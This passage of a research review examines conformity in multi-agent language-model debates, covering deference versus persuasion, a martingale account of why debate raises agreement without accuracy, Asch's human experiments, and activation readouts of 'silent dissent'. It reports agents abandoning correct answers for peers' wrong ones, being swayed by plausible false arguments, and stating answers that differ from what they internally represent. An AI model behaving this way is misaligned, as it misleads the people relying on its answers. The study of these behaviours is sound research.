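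Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in the first round. When Shu left it out, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so Doubao's votes did not create the pattern. The six-judge analysis provides little evidence about the missing programs, because it covers only 298 programs, seven more than before. Shu suggests treating repeated unreadable output as an easily obtained sign that a case is contested, but one model was behind most of the failures, so the sign might not work for another panel.

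### How soon other groups agree

Wang and colleagues' three models also agreed early, reaching unanimity after an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject and counting the blind round as the first. The averages are low partly because the models agreed on just over half of the questions before any debate. Of the 1,963 questions on which they initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics.

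Once agents agree, they tend to stay in agreement. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The study continued the debate in 651 cases where the agents had agreed in the first round, and in 96% of those cases they still agreed after the second.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the errors in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. A model labelled the transcripts and could give each one several labels. It found "premature consensus" in 1,913 of them (59.6%), meaning that agents settled too early or followed the majority without checking the answer. Errors of all kinds were most frequent in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. Shu's panel converged at the same point.

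Hindsight may explain part of that count. The labelling prompt treated the debate as a failure, and quick agreement on a wrong answer is easy to call premature. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but they labelled the successful ones with a different prompt that hid the outcome. In another part of the study, they hid the outcome of 304 debates, half of which ended in a wrong answer. The label then applied to 134 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, so agents that agree without checking are apparently often right.

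It also matters whether the agents had read each other's responses before they agreed. When they were unanimous in the first, blind round, they were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer debates. Easy questions probably explain much of this difference, but agents who agreed in the blind round had at least reached their answers separately.

Pitre and colleagues' groups overturned their first majority more often than Shu's panel did. They corrected about a third of the wrong initial majorities and abandoned about a tenth of the right ones. Letting agents retrieve text cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require facts from several documents. By contrast, changing the number of agents, their roles or the hierarchy had no clear effect on premature consensus.

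Becker (2024) had already reported quick agreement in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, where three copies of Llama-3-70B with different expert roles improved a shared draft. Most discussions ended within three turns, often settling on the first agent's draft, where a turn usually meant that each agent had spoken once. The average ranged from 1.52 to 2.61 turns and was highest when each agent saw only its neighbour's messages. Agents took longer over harder examples. But the discussion stopped once all three said they agreed, and the second and third agents always saw another agent's response before giving their own, so the transcripts can't show whether either would have written something different alone.

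### Who speaks first

When agents speak in turn, only the first speaker gives its opening answer without seeing another agent's. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how much this helps the first speaker in *When Order Matters*. In each debate, one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one spoke in a fixed order for four rounds. They tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the stronger model either first or last.

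They also asked each model the questions alone to learn its initial answers. When the two sides started with different answers and the group chose one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Both figures were higher than the 62.3% the stronger model scored alone, so the weaker models contributed something.

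Xu and colleagues call this first-speaker bias, but the stronger model's place in the order also determines how much opposition it meets. If it speaks last rather than first, it has usually just read two matching answers, because the weaker models are copies of each other and the second has read the first's answer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking early from the effect of facing a majority. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which agents wrote their views independently, and the views placed later in the prompt had more influence. The two findings are compatible, since a first speaker affects what the others write, while a view's place in the prompt only affects how the prompt is read.

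One of their debates shows how a correct answer can be lost without ever appearing in the discussion. The question was what engineers base the dimensions of a key on, a key being the piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. When it answered alone, the stronger model correctly gave the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, both weaker models answered with the thickness of the key, and the stronger model, which went last, gave the same answer and never mentioned the diameter. All three kept the wrong answer to the end.

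Xu and colleagues then instructed the stronger model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong evidence. This time it defended the diameter, and both weaker models adopted that answer in the next round. Across all the questions, the instruction increased the stronger model's share of disputes won by 9.6 percentage points and accuracy by 1.6 points. A blind round like Shu's would also have recorded the right answer, but that answer would still have lost the vote two to one.

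## Separating deference from second thoughts and persuasion

Shu's controls separated second thoughts from the other judges' influence, but only for a whole panel's level of agreement. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two for each agent's answer.

Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, without seeing one another's answers. They disagreed on 1,048. Hao and colleagues had complete records for 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its blind answer:

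1. *Self-reflection.* The prompt shows the agent its earlier answer and asks it to reconsider. This is the no-peer control.
2. *Answers only.* The prompt also shows the other four agents' answers.
3. *Full reasoning.* The prompt also shows the other agents' reasoning.

Let *b* be the agent's blind answer, and *s*, *o* and *r* its answers in the three runs. Every pair falls into one of five categories.

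| Category | Pattern | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | *s* ≠ *b* | 1,923 |
| Strict conformity | *s* = *b*, but *o* is a peer's different answer | 960 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | *s* = *o* = *b*, but *r* is a peer's different answer | 487 |
| Other changes | Mostly to answers that no peer gave | 143 |
| Stable | *s* = *o* = *r* = *b* | 1,687 |

In 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs (36.98%), the agent changed its answer without seeing any peer. It kept its answer in the other 3,277, but in 960 of those (29.3%) it adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers. In the answers-only run, the agent changed its answer in 2,436 pairs (46.85% of all pairs). The no-peer control shows that in 1,342 of these it also changed when alone.

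### How firm the 29.3% is

Each pair had only one self-reflection run, and GPT-4o's answers vary between runs even at temperature 0. On a harder test, GPQA-Diamond, two identical blind calls gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. An agent could therefore keep its answer in one run and change it in another by chance.

In Hao and colleagues' data, the agent changed its answer in 1,094 pairs when it saw its peers' answers but not when alone, and in 581 pairs it did the reverse. Peers may have led some of those 581 agents to keep their answers, and chance may explain the rest. Chance must also account for some of the 960 cases of strict conformity. The net increase in changes was only 513 pairs, about 10% of the total. Hao and colleagues note that a single run can miss real conformity, but it can also overcount it. A second self-reflection run would show how many of the "stable" agents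 would have changed anyway.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. In a check on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Other models behaved very differently. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers, so subtracting its rate when alone from this rate would give a negative amount of conformity.

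"Strict conformity" also covers more than deference. An agent that sees four answers that differ from its own may defer to them, or it may take them as a sign that it made a mistake, check its work and find an error. This design can't distinguish between the two. Asking agents again in private would identify only those that had changed their public answer but kept their private one.

### Corrections, new errors and the group's vote

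Hao and colleagues next looked at whether the changes helped.

| Kind of change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Second thoughts had the best ratio of corrections to new errors. Strict conformity produced slightly more corrections than new errors. Agents that changed their answers only after reading reasons introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

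An agent can adopt the right answer from a peer only if a peer has it. Of the 1,811 pairs in which the agent was wrong and kept its answer when alone, 891 had no peer with the right answer. In the other 920, 38% of the agents adopted it. Among agents that started with the right answer and kept it when alone, 20% adopted a wrong one. Part of this gap arises because agents with right answers usually had more peers who agreed with them. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for the number of agreeing peers, the rates were 33.1% and 24.4%. The remaining gap may mean that agents can sometimes recognise a right answer, or that they are less committed to wrong answers.

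The number of peers on each side had a much larger effect. Agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one in 68% of cases when no peer shared the right answer, and in 6% when three of the four peers did. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues constructed the four peers' answers for 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer. The share of these agents that ended with the right answer was 5.6% with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

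Models differ in how many peers must disagree with them before they change their opinion. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found that GPT-4o mini could shift its opinion when only a minority of its peers disagreed, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did so only when more than 70% disagreed.

Individual agents were more accurate on the disputed questions after reading their peers' reasoning (45.9%) than after self-reflection (42.2%). But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was equally accurate after either one, at 77.35%, up from 76.22% before the agents reconsidered. Compared with self-reflection, full reasoning changed 107 majority votes from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more model tokens. Summaries of the paper's June 2026 version reach a harsher conclusion than the autumn revision, in which Hao and colleagues call convergence an ambiguous signal and find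 that peers can help when one of them has the right answer.

Making agents more stubborn did not help either. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top fifth to change their answers only for a concrete reason. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points in that group and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The method could predict which agents were likely to switch, but not whether switching would improve their answers.

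### An adoption rate of 85.5%

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report a much higher figure for conformity. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model through three rounds on hard mathematics and science questions. They report "modal sycophancy" of up to 85.5%, which they describe as agents abandoning their own reasoning to adopt the most common peer answer.

The measure is broader than that description. In two appendix tables, it includes every agent whose answer matches the most common peer answer, whether or not the agent changed its answer, and the main figures appear to use the same count. An agent that agreed with its peers and was right from the start would therefore count as sycophantic, even if it never changed its answer. The 85.5% comes from Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions, where on average 87.2% of a team already agreed before any exchange.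 For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, the rate reached 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of agents changed their answers.

Comparing debate with the study's no-peer control, in which models reconsider alone, is more informative. On the same multiple-choice questions, an average of 90.1% of a Qwen2.5-7B team agreed after debate, compared with 81.7% in the control, so the peers added about 8 percentage points. The team's accuracy was 6 points lower after debate, at 60.7% compared with 66.7%. Both differences are far smaller than a reader would expect from the 85.5% figure.

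Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed some agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B teams did better with this irrelevant reasoning (63.2%) than with relevant reasoning (58.8%). The irrelevant text may have contained useful arithmetic, but the peers' work on the actual problem was no more helpful.

Another model, Ministral-3-8B, lost its right answers without conforming. On the mathematics questions, agents that held a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading nine peers' responses. Yet agreement was lower after debate than after self-reflection (42.3% compared with 55.2%), and so was the team's accuracy (20.7% compared with 48.3%). The extra text seems to have confused the agents, and counting only the changed answers could easily make this confusion look like deference.

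### Why debate can raise agreement without raising accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason why agents might converge without becoming more accurate. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight αₖ, and it chooses answer *k* with probability

*p*ₖ = αₖ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

After each round, the agent looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. If *p*(*t*) is the agent's probability of choosing the right answer after round *t*, Choi and colleagues prove that

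E[*p*(*t*) | weights after round *t*−1] = *p*(*t*−1)

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. It can rise or fall in any one debate, but over many debates the changes average out to zero.

Suppose three identical agents choose between two answers, with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5. Each agent's answer in a round adds one unit to the weight on that answer. If *c* of the three agents are right, the probability becomes (3 + *c*)/8.

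| Right answers given | Chance of this happening | New probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is

0.064 × 0.375 + 0.288 × 0.500 + 0.432 × 0.625 + 0.216 × 0.750 = 0.600

which is where the agents started. A majority vote on their first answers would be right 64.8% of the time. If they answer again after the exchange, the vote is right 64.2% of the time, while the chance of a unanimous vote rises from 28.0% to 31.4%. The vote accounts for the whole improvement over a single agent, and the debate adds only agreement.

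The result depends on strong assumptions. Each agent's probability of being right must equal the average among the agents it sees, as it does when identical agents all see one another. The updating rule also gives right and wrong answers equal influence, however good the arguments for them. The theorem therefore assumes that arguments don't favour the truth, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. The model also doesn't allow agents to improve by reconsidering alone, whereas Hao and colleagues' agents did, from 36.9% to 42.2% accuracy on the disputed questions.

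In Choi and colleagues' tests on seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% accuracy with an immediate vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The agents' average individual accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But it would also stay flat if good arguments corrected some agents while wrong majorities misled as many others, so we can't tell from average accuracy which of these happened.

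Conformity even helped in one variant. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's average after two rounds rose from 73.3% to 76.3%. The rule preserved majority answers, which were usually right, though the result was no better than voting immediately.

Batra and colleagues measured how often a debate merely consolidates the initial majority. Among groups that started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, 73–83% settled on the initial majority's answer, depending on the model. If agents copied one another at random until they all agreed, that answer would win 67% of the time. The majority's advantage beyond random copying was therefore modest, and it could come from the number of agents or from better arguments. Compared with an immediate vote, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the three models. For the third, the estimated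 gain was half a point and uncertain.

### Errors that all the agents share

The same drift is harmful when most agents start with the same mistake. Estornell and Liu (2024) argue in *Multi-LLM Debate* that similar models tend to converge on the majority opinion. If that opinion is a misconception they all learned from similar training data, debate is likely to reinforce it.

In the numerical example, a misleading question might reverse the weights, with 2 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one. Each agent would then be right 40% of the time, and a majority vote would be right only 35.2% of the time. Adding more copies would make the vote less accurate, and the expected belief would not move towards the right answer.

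Hao and colleagues' totals imply that all five GPT-4o agents gave the same wrong answer on about 560 of the 4,900 questions, nearly half of those that the first vote got wrong. The experiment left these questions out of the second round because the agents already agreed, so its conformity rates exclude errors that all the agents shared from the start. The agents also had nothing to learn from one another's answers on those questions.

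### What persuasion would look like

Reasons do sometimes change agents' answers. In the 487 cases of reasoning-only adoption, agents had kept their answers both when alone and after seeing the bare answers. As with strict conformity, run-to-run variation may explain some of these cases.

To find out what kind of reasoning persuades agents, Hao and colleagues gave them one peer message supporting a wrong answer, in one of four forms. One form, generic text, praised the answer without addressing the question, for example by saying it fitted "the overall context". The table shows the percentage of agents that adopted the wrong answer.

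| Peer message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Answer with generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Answer with a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models adopted the wrong answer more often after a specific argument than after generic text, whereas an agent that only deferred would have responded to both alike. The generic text also swayed GPT-4o, while DeepSeek became more resistant to it. The rates are far above those of an ordinary debate because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o was already easy to mislead. The specific arguments were also longer than the generic text, which may explain part of the difference.

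Batra and colleagues measured how far a peer's message moved a model towards the peer's answer before the model wrote anything. For Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's reasoning without the final answer line shifted the log-odds by 1.31, compared with 0.59 for the answer alone. The reasoning will often have revealed the answer, so this doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer.

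The peer's description also affected how much it influenced the models. Whether the peer was described as having a strong or poor track record mattered more than whether it was called a professor or a member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to a source with a good record is still deference, but it is often reasonable.

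### Convergence on the Ship of Theseus

Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, argue that agents converge through persuasion, adopting some views more readily than others rather than agreeing with whoever is speaking.

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, a 2025 preprint by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, describes discussions among 140 agents, all copies of the same model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent held an opinion on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. At each step, one agent argued for its opinion and another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. An agent that accepted moved one point towards the speaker.

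Agents were more likely to accept an argument from a speaker who agreed with the statement more than they did. They were probably not just deferring to the speaker, since deference would not favour one direction. They were probably not just following the majority either, because in one version most agents began by strongly disagreeing, and the preprint reports that populations came to agree with the statement in almost every setting.

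But the preprint interpreted the results differently and named "agreeableness and sycophancy" as the agents' main characteristics. It also reports that populations came to agree both with the statement that the ship is the same and with the statement that it is different. If the agents had been following the better arguments, they should have ended on the same side of the puzzle both times. They seem to have favoured agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contained, rather than deferring to a partner or being persuaded by reasons.

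The revised manuscript by Cau and colleagues weakens this objection for one model. Over ten runs, Llama agents that discussed the "different" statement mostly ended in mild disagreement, which is closer to their position on the "same" statement. Mistral agents still agreed with both statements. The manuscript compares the agents with a simulation in which opinions move at random, which rules out chance but not a bias towards the statement. To test for that bias, some speakers would have to state their opinion without giving an argument.

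Cau and Pansanella report that agents in these debates often produced fallacious arguments and that these arguments influenced other agents' opinions, so persuasion was not always a sign of good reasoning either.

In other simulations, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that the opinion on which a group settled depended strongly on the topic and the models' biases, and little on the members' starting opinions. According to *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents typically moved towards a particular point for each topic, usually after the first round, and agents that started farther from it moved more.

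As in Reza's debate about Detroit, each agent may simply have returned to the view it would give if asked alone. Researchers could test this by assigning the same starting opinions and asking each agent to reconsider without a partner.

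## What agents that give in still represent

An agent that switches to its peers' answer may have changed its mind or may only be saying that it agrees. Psychologists in the 1950s had to tell these two cases apart in people, and relied mostly on interviews and private questionnaires. With language models, researchers can also look for traces of the original answer in the model's activations.

### Asch's lines

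Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated a college student among seven to nine others and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer, and the student spoke next to last. Students who judged the lines alone were right more than 99% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group went along with its wrong answers 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

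Asch (1955) reported that a single opponent hardly changed people's answers. People gave wrong answers 13.6% of the time with two opponents and 31.8% with three, and larger groups added little. When one partner answered correctly, people made errors only a quarter as often. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) still found an error rate of 33% in Switzerland, or 25% when they paid for right answers.

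Asch also interviewed the students, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had decided that they must be wrong. One said of his own choice, "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right." Asch called this yielding at the level of judgment. Others yielded at the level of action, going along to avoid standing out even though they did not think the group saw better. Errors fell to 12.5% when 14 students wrote their answers down while the group spoke aloud, though most of them still assumed that Asch would compare their answers with the group's.

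Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, distinguishes public conformity from private acceptance. In an early experiment, Kelman had schoolchildren hear a message that contradicted their opinions about comic books and then write essays. Children who were strongly pressured to support the message, and rewarded for doing so, supported it most in their essays. But in a later questionnaire, opinions had changed more among children who had been freer to choose. Kelman calls going along to gain a reward or approval "compliance", and expects it to last only while the person exerting the influence can observe it.

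People can also yield for two reasons at once. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes wanting to meet others' expectations from treating others' answers as evidence. In its version of Asch's experiment, students faced 24 wrong group answers and followed 7.08 of them on average. Students who first wrote their own answer on a sheet that nobody would collect followed 1.67 on average.

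### A step that nobody mentions

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) put language models in the position of Asch's student. They first tried to find an agent's original multiple-choice answer in its activations while it stated a different one. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, regardless of the agents' own answers. The method should still have found each agent's own letter, but it ranked that letter first in none of the 1,000 cases.

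They therefore looked for a premise instead of the answer. To complete "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Ni and Zou call the middle step, Spain, the bridge. The experiment works like this:

1. The agent completes the statement alone. It continues only if it is right.
2. Three scripted peers complete the same statement with "Rome", the right answer to a question about a different country.
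3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again, with its first answer still in view.
4. Just before the agent answers, the researchers look for "Spain" in its activations. Nobody has written the word.

This study counts an agent as giving in if its second answer is "Rome", the peers' wrong answer. A no-peer control matters less here than in most debates, because an agent that reconsidered on its own would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Ni and Zou used only facts for which a model could complete each step separately as well as the whole statement, which left 3–9% of a large collection, depending on the model.

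### How to read a word from activations

At each layer ℓ, a model holds a long list of numbers, *h*_ℓ, for each position in the text. To choose its next word, the model multiplies the last layer's list, *h*_L, by a fixed table *W*, which gives every model token in its vocabulary a score. In an agent that is about to give in, "Rome" will have the highest score. "Spain" is easier to look for in earlier layers.

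The simplest method, the logit lens, applies *W* to an earlier layer as if it were the last. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that this works near the output but often fails in early layers, because they do not yet arrange information in the form *W* decodes.

The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. Researchers calculate how a small change in each number at layer ℓ would change each number at the last layer, and average the results over many positions in ordinary text. This gives a second table, *J*_ℓ:

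*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_L / ∂*h*_ℓ

scores at layer ℓ = *W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)

Here "norm" is a rescaling that the model always applies before *W*. The logit lens uses the same formula without *J*_ℓ. If "Spain" gets a high score, activations like these tend to make the model more likely to output "Spain", now or later in the text. The translation is approximate because it uses one average for every text.

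Ni and Zou checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-scoring model tokens, out of at least 128,000. They ran the same check for an unrelated bridge that never appeared in the conversation. The readout is the first check's success rate minus the second's, averaged over agents and over a range of layers fixed before the test. For example, if "Spain" made the top 100 in 87% of checks and the unrelated country in 2%, the readout would be 0.85.

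### Four models against three peers

| Model | Gave in | Readout in agents that gave in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Readout in those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When agents could see their first answer, those from three of the models stated their peers' answer while still representing the bridge to their own. Llama's 0.03 is statistically distinguishable from zero but negligible. On the same agents and layers, the logit lens gave readouts of 0.06 or less, so a researcher using only that method would have found almost nothing.

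Ni and Zou decline to conclude from the table that the models that give in most retain least. When they divided each readout by the one for agents whose peers had agreed with them, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher than Gemma (0.45 compared with 0.35), although it gave in more often. They also examined different layers in different models and used a different prompt format for Llama.

The bridge usually ranked below the top 10 model tokens. When Ni and Zou counted only those 10 instead of the top 100, the readout fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. Giving in also lowered the readout compared with the same questions when the peers agreed with the agent. It fell to 89% of that level for Qwen3.5-4B, 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama.

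The Sagrada Familia example also doesn't reflect the results from three of the four models, where no agent gave in on questions about capitals. Those models' results come from questions such as which country a person was born in, where the bridge is the city of birth.

How often the models gave in depended heavily on how the peers argued. When the peers also stated a wrong bridge ("The country where the Sagrada Familia is located is Italy"), the models gave in about as often as before or more. When the peers named the right bridge but drew the wrong conclusion from it, Llama gave in only 8% of the time instead of 90%, and Qwen3.5-4B never did. A single peer who stated only a wrong answer moved at most 10% of agents. But larger groups did not always have more influence. Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time and to five peers 8% of the time.

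### Hiding the first answer

An agent that has already written "Madrid" could infer "Spain" from its own earlier answer. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". Agents that gave in still represented the bridge in all four models, including Llama, so the models can work out the bridge from the question alone.

"Dissent" here may therefore mean that the agent works out the first step again whenever it reads the question and then states something else, without holding on to an earlier view.

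But models don't always work out the bridge. In another check, a coordinator required agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, and they almost always complied. The readout was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and no more than 0.04 for the others. Nobody had tried to persuade these agents, yet most showed no trace of the bridge. A high readout is therefore informative, but a readout near zero doesn't show that an agent has changed its mind.

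Hiding the first answer also raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%. This resembles Deutsch and Gerard's result, in which students who could see their own written answer yielded far less. But the prompt format may be a simpler explanation. The prompt for Qwen and Gemma is a transcript that stops mid-sentence, just after three peers have completed the same sentence in the same words. A model that simply continues the pattern will write "Rome", and its own earlier "Madrid" gives it another pattern to follow. Ni and Zou acknowledge that the repeated sentences make the setting less realistic. Either way, whether a program shows agents their previous answers may greatly affect how much they agree.

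### Bringing the original answer back

A model may represent a premise without using it. The Jacobian lens also gives a direction in the activations for each token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) associates this direction with the model's disposition to say the token. Ni and Zou added the bridge's direction to the activations of agents that had given in, just before those agents answered. If "Spain" still led to "Madrid", strengthening "Spain" should make the agents answer "Madrid" again.

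Adding the bridge brought back the original answer only in the two Qwen models. That answer became the most likely one for 41% of Qwen3.5-4B agents, compared with 8% when Ni and Zou added an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error meet. These figures are for the strength that worked best, which Ni and Zou chose after seeing the results for all strengths. Gemma's share never exceeded 4%, and Llama's was zero. Adding the direction of the original answer brought that answer back in 66–98% of cases, so the technique itself worked in every model.

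Gemma's bridge was as easy to read as Qwen3.6-27B's, but strengthening it had no effect. The bridge may play no part in Gemma's answer, or strengthening it at a single point may miss the way Gemma uses it.

### A premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou state that their readout shows what an agent represents, not what it believes. They still compare the Qwen agents to people who comply in public without accepting in private. Asch's interviews are a reason to be careful with that comparison. The student whose own choice "still looked best" saw the lines correctly but sincerely thought the others were right. A readout of what he saw would have classed him as a silent dissenter. An agent could likewise represent the right bridge but treat three unanimous peers as better evidence.

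Asking the agent again in private, as studies of withholding do, would come closer to testing Kelman's distinction. If the agent returned to its first answer once its peers could no longer see its reply, it would be reasonable to call its earlier agreement compliance.

Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely, and tried replacing the agents' stated votes with votes read from their activations. After the first exchange, the stated votes were at least as accurate as the activation-based votes in every model (76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). Few agents gave in during these debates, and only Llama had enough to analyse (29). Their readout was 0.20, well above the 0.03 with scripted peers.

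### Agreement stated before it settles

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, looked for agreement itself in the models' activations during longer conversations. Two copies of a model, instructed to start from opposite views, discussed a choice with no correct answer, such as whether to act on instinct or plan carefully. They exchanged arguments for ten rounds and ended every message with a choice of A or B, which the program removed before passing the message on. The main analysis covers only conversations that began in disagreement, using Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B.

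Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether an agent was agreeing with its partner's last message, based on the agent's activations as it chose A or B. The classifier gives each turn a score, and a higher score means the activations look more like agreement.

In single conversations, this number was too noisy to show whether a particular agent meant what it said. It switched between rising and falling at 54–71% of turns, depending on the model and topic, compared with about 67% for a series of unrelated random numbers. The agents' stated choices were much steadier, changing 0.3 to 2.5 times per agent on average.

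Averaging over many conversations removed much of the noise, and the average mostly rose with stated agreement. The curve linking the two fit modestly, with an average score of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.5 is no better than predicting a constant.

The averages also suggest that internal agreement lags behind stated agreement, as Simhi and colleagues conclude. After an agent switched to its partner's choice, its activations still differed from those of agents that had agreed from the start, and the difference shrank over the next few turns. Agents also hedged more after switching.

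But the prompt of an agent that has just switched still contains its own arguments for the other side, while the prompt of an agent that agreed all along does not. That alone could make their activations differ, and the effect could fade as the conversation continues. The measure also shows only how far apart the two groups' activations are, not which group's activations look more like agreement.

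This lag is compatible with Batra and colleagues' finding that agents often favour their new answer before they write anything. An agent can already favour a new answer while its activations still differ from those of an agent that has held that answer all along.

### A two-state model of convergence

Simhi and colleagues found that a simple model describes how stated agreement grows. At each turn, a pair of agents either agrees or disagrees. An agreeing pair disagrees at the next turn with probability *a*, and a disagreeing pair agrees at the next turn with probability *b*. Both probabilities stay the same throughout the discussion and don't depend on the pair's earlier states.

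Let *p*(*t*) be the share of pairs that agree after *t* turns. The pairs that agree at the next turn are those that already agreed and stayed, plus those that disagreed and came round:

*p*(*t*+1) = (1 − *a*) *p*(*t*) + *b* (1 − *p*(*t*)) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) *p*(*t*)

Agreement stops changing at the level *p*\* where *p*\* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) *p*\*, which gives *p*\* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). Subtracting this equation from the one above gives

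*p*(*t*+1) − *p*\* = (1 − *a* − *b*) (*p*(*t*) − *p*\*)

so the distance to the final level is multiplied by the same factor at every turn. If every pair starts in disagreement, *p*(0) = 0 and

*p*(*t*) = *b*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*)

Suppose that at each turn 5% of agreeing pairs start to disagree and 20% of disagreeing pairs come to agree, so *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20. The final level of agreement is 0.20/0.25 = 80%, and the factor is 0.75.

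| Turn | Pairs that agree | Gain since the previous turn (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 35.0% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 46.3% | 11.3 |
| 4 | 54.7% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 61.0% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 75.5% | 1.5 |

The gain in agreement at turn *t* is *b*(1 − *a* − *b*)^(*t*−1), so each gain is three-quarters of the one before. A disagreeing pair has a 20% chance of agreeing at every turn, so the agents are no more persuasive at the first turn than at the tenth. The gains shrink because fewer pairs still disagree, while more pairs agree and could start to disagree. Agreement can therefore rise mostly in the early turns without any growing pressure to agree.

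The first turn produces a fraction *a* + *b* of the whole rise, which is a quarter here. In Shu's panel, about 93% of the rise came in one round, so *a* + *b* would have to be about 0.93.

Asch found no sign of growing pressure in people either. When 19 students faced 36 wrong group answers in a row, they averaged 4.1, 4.7 and 4.8 errors in successive sets of 12, and the differences were not significant.

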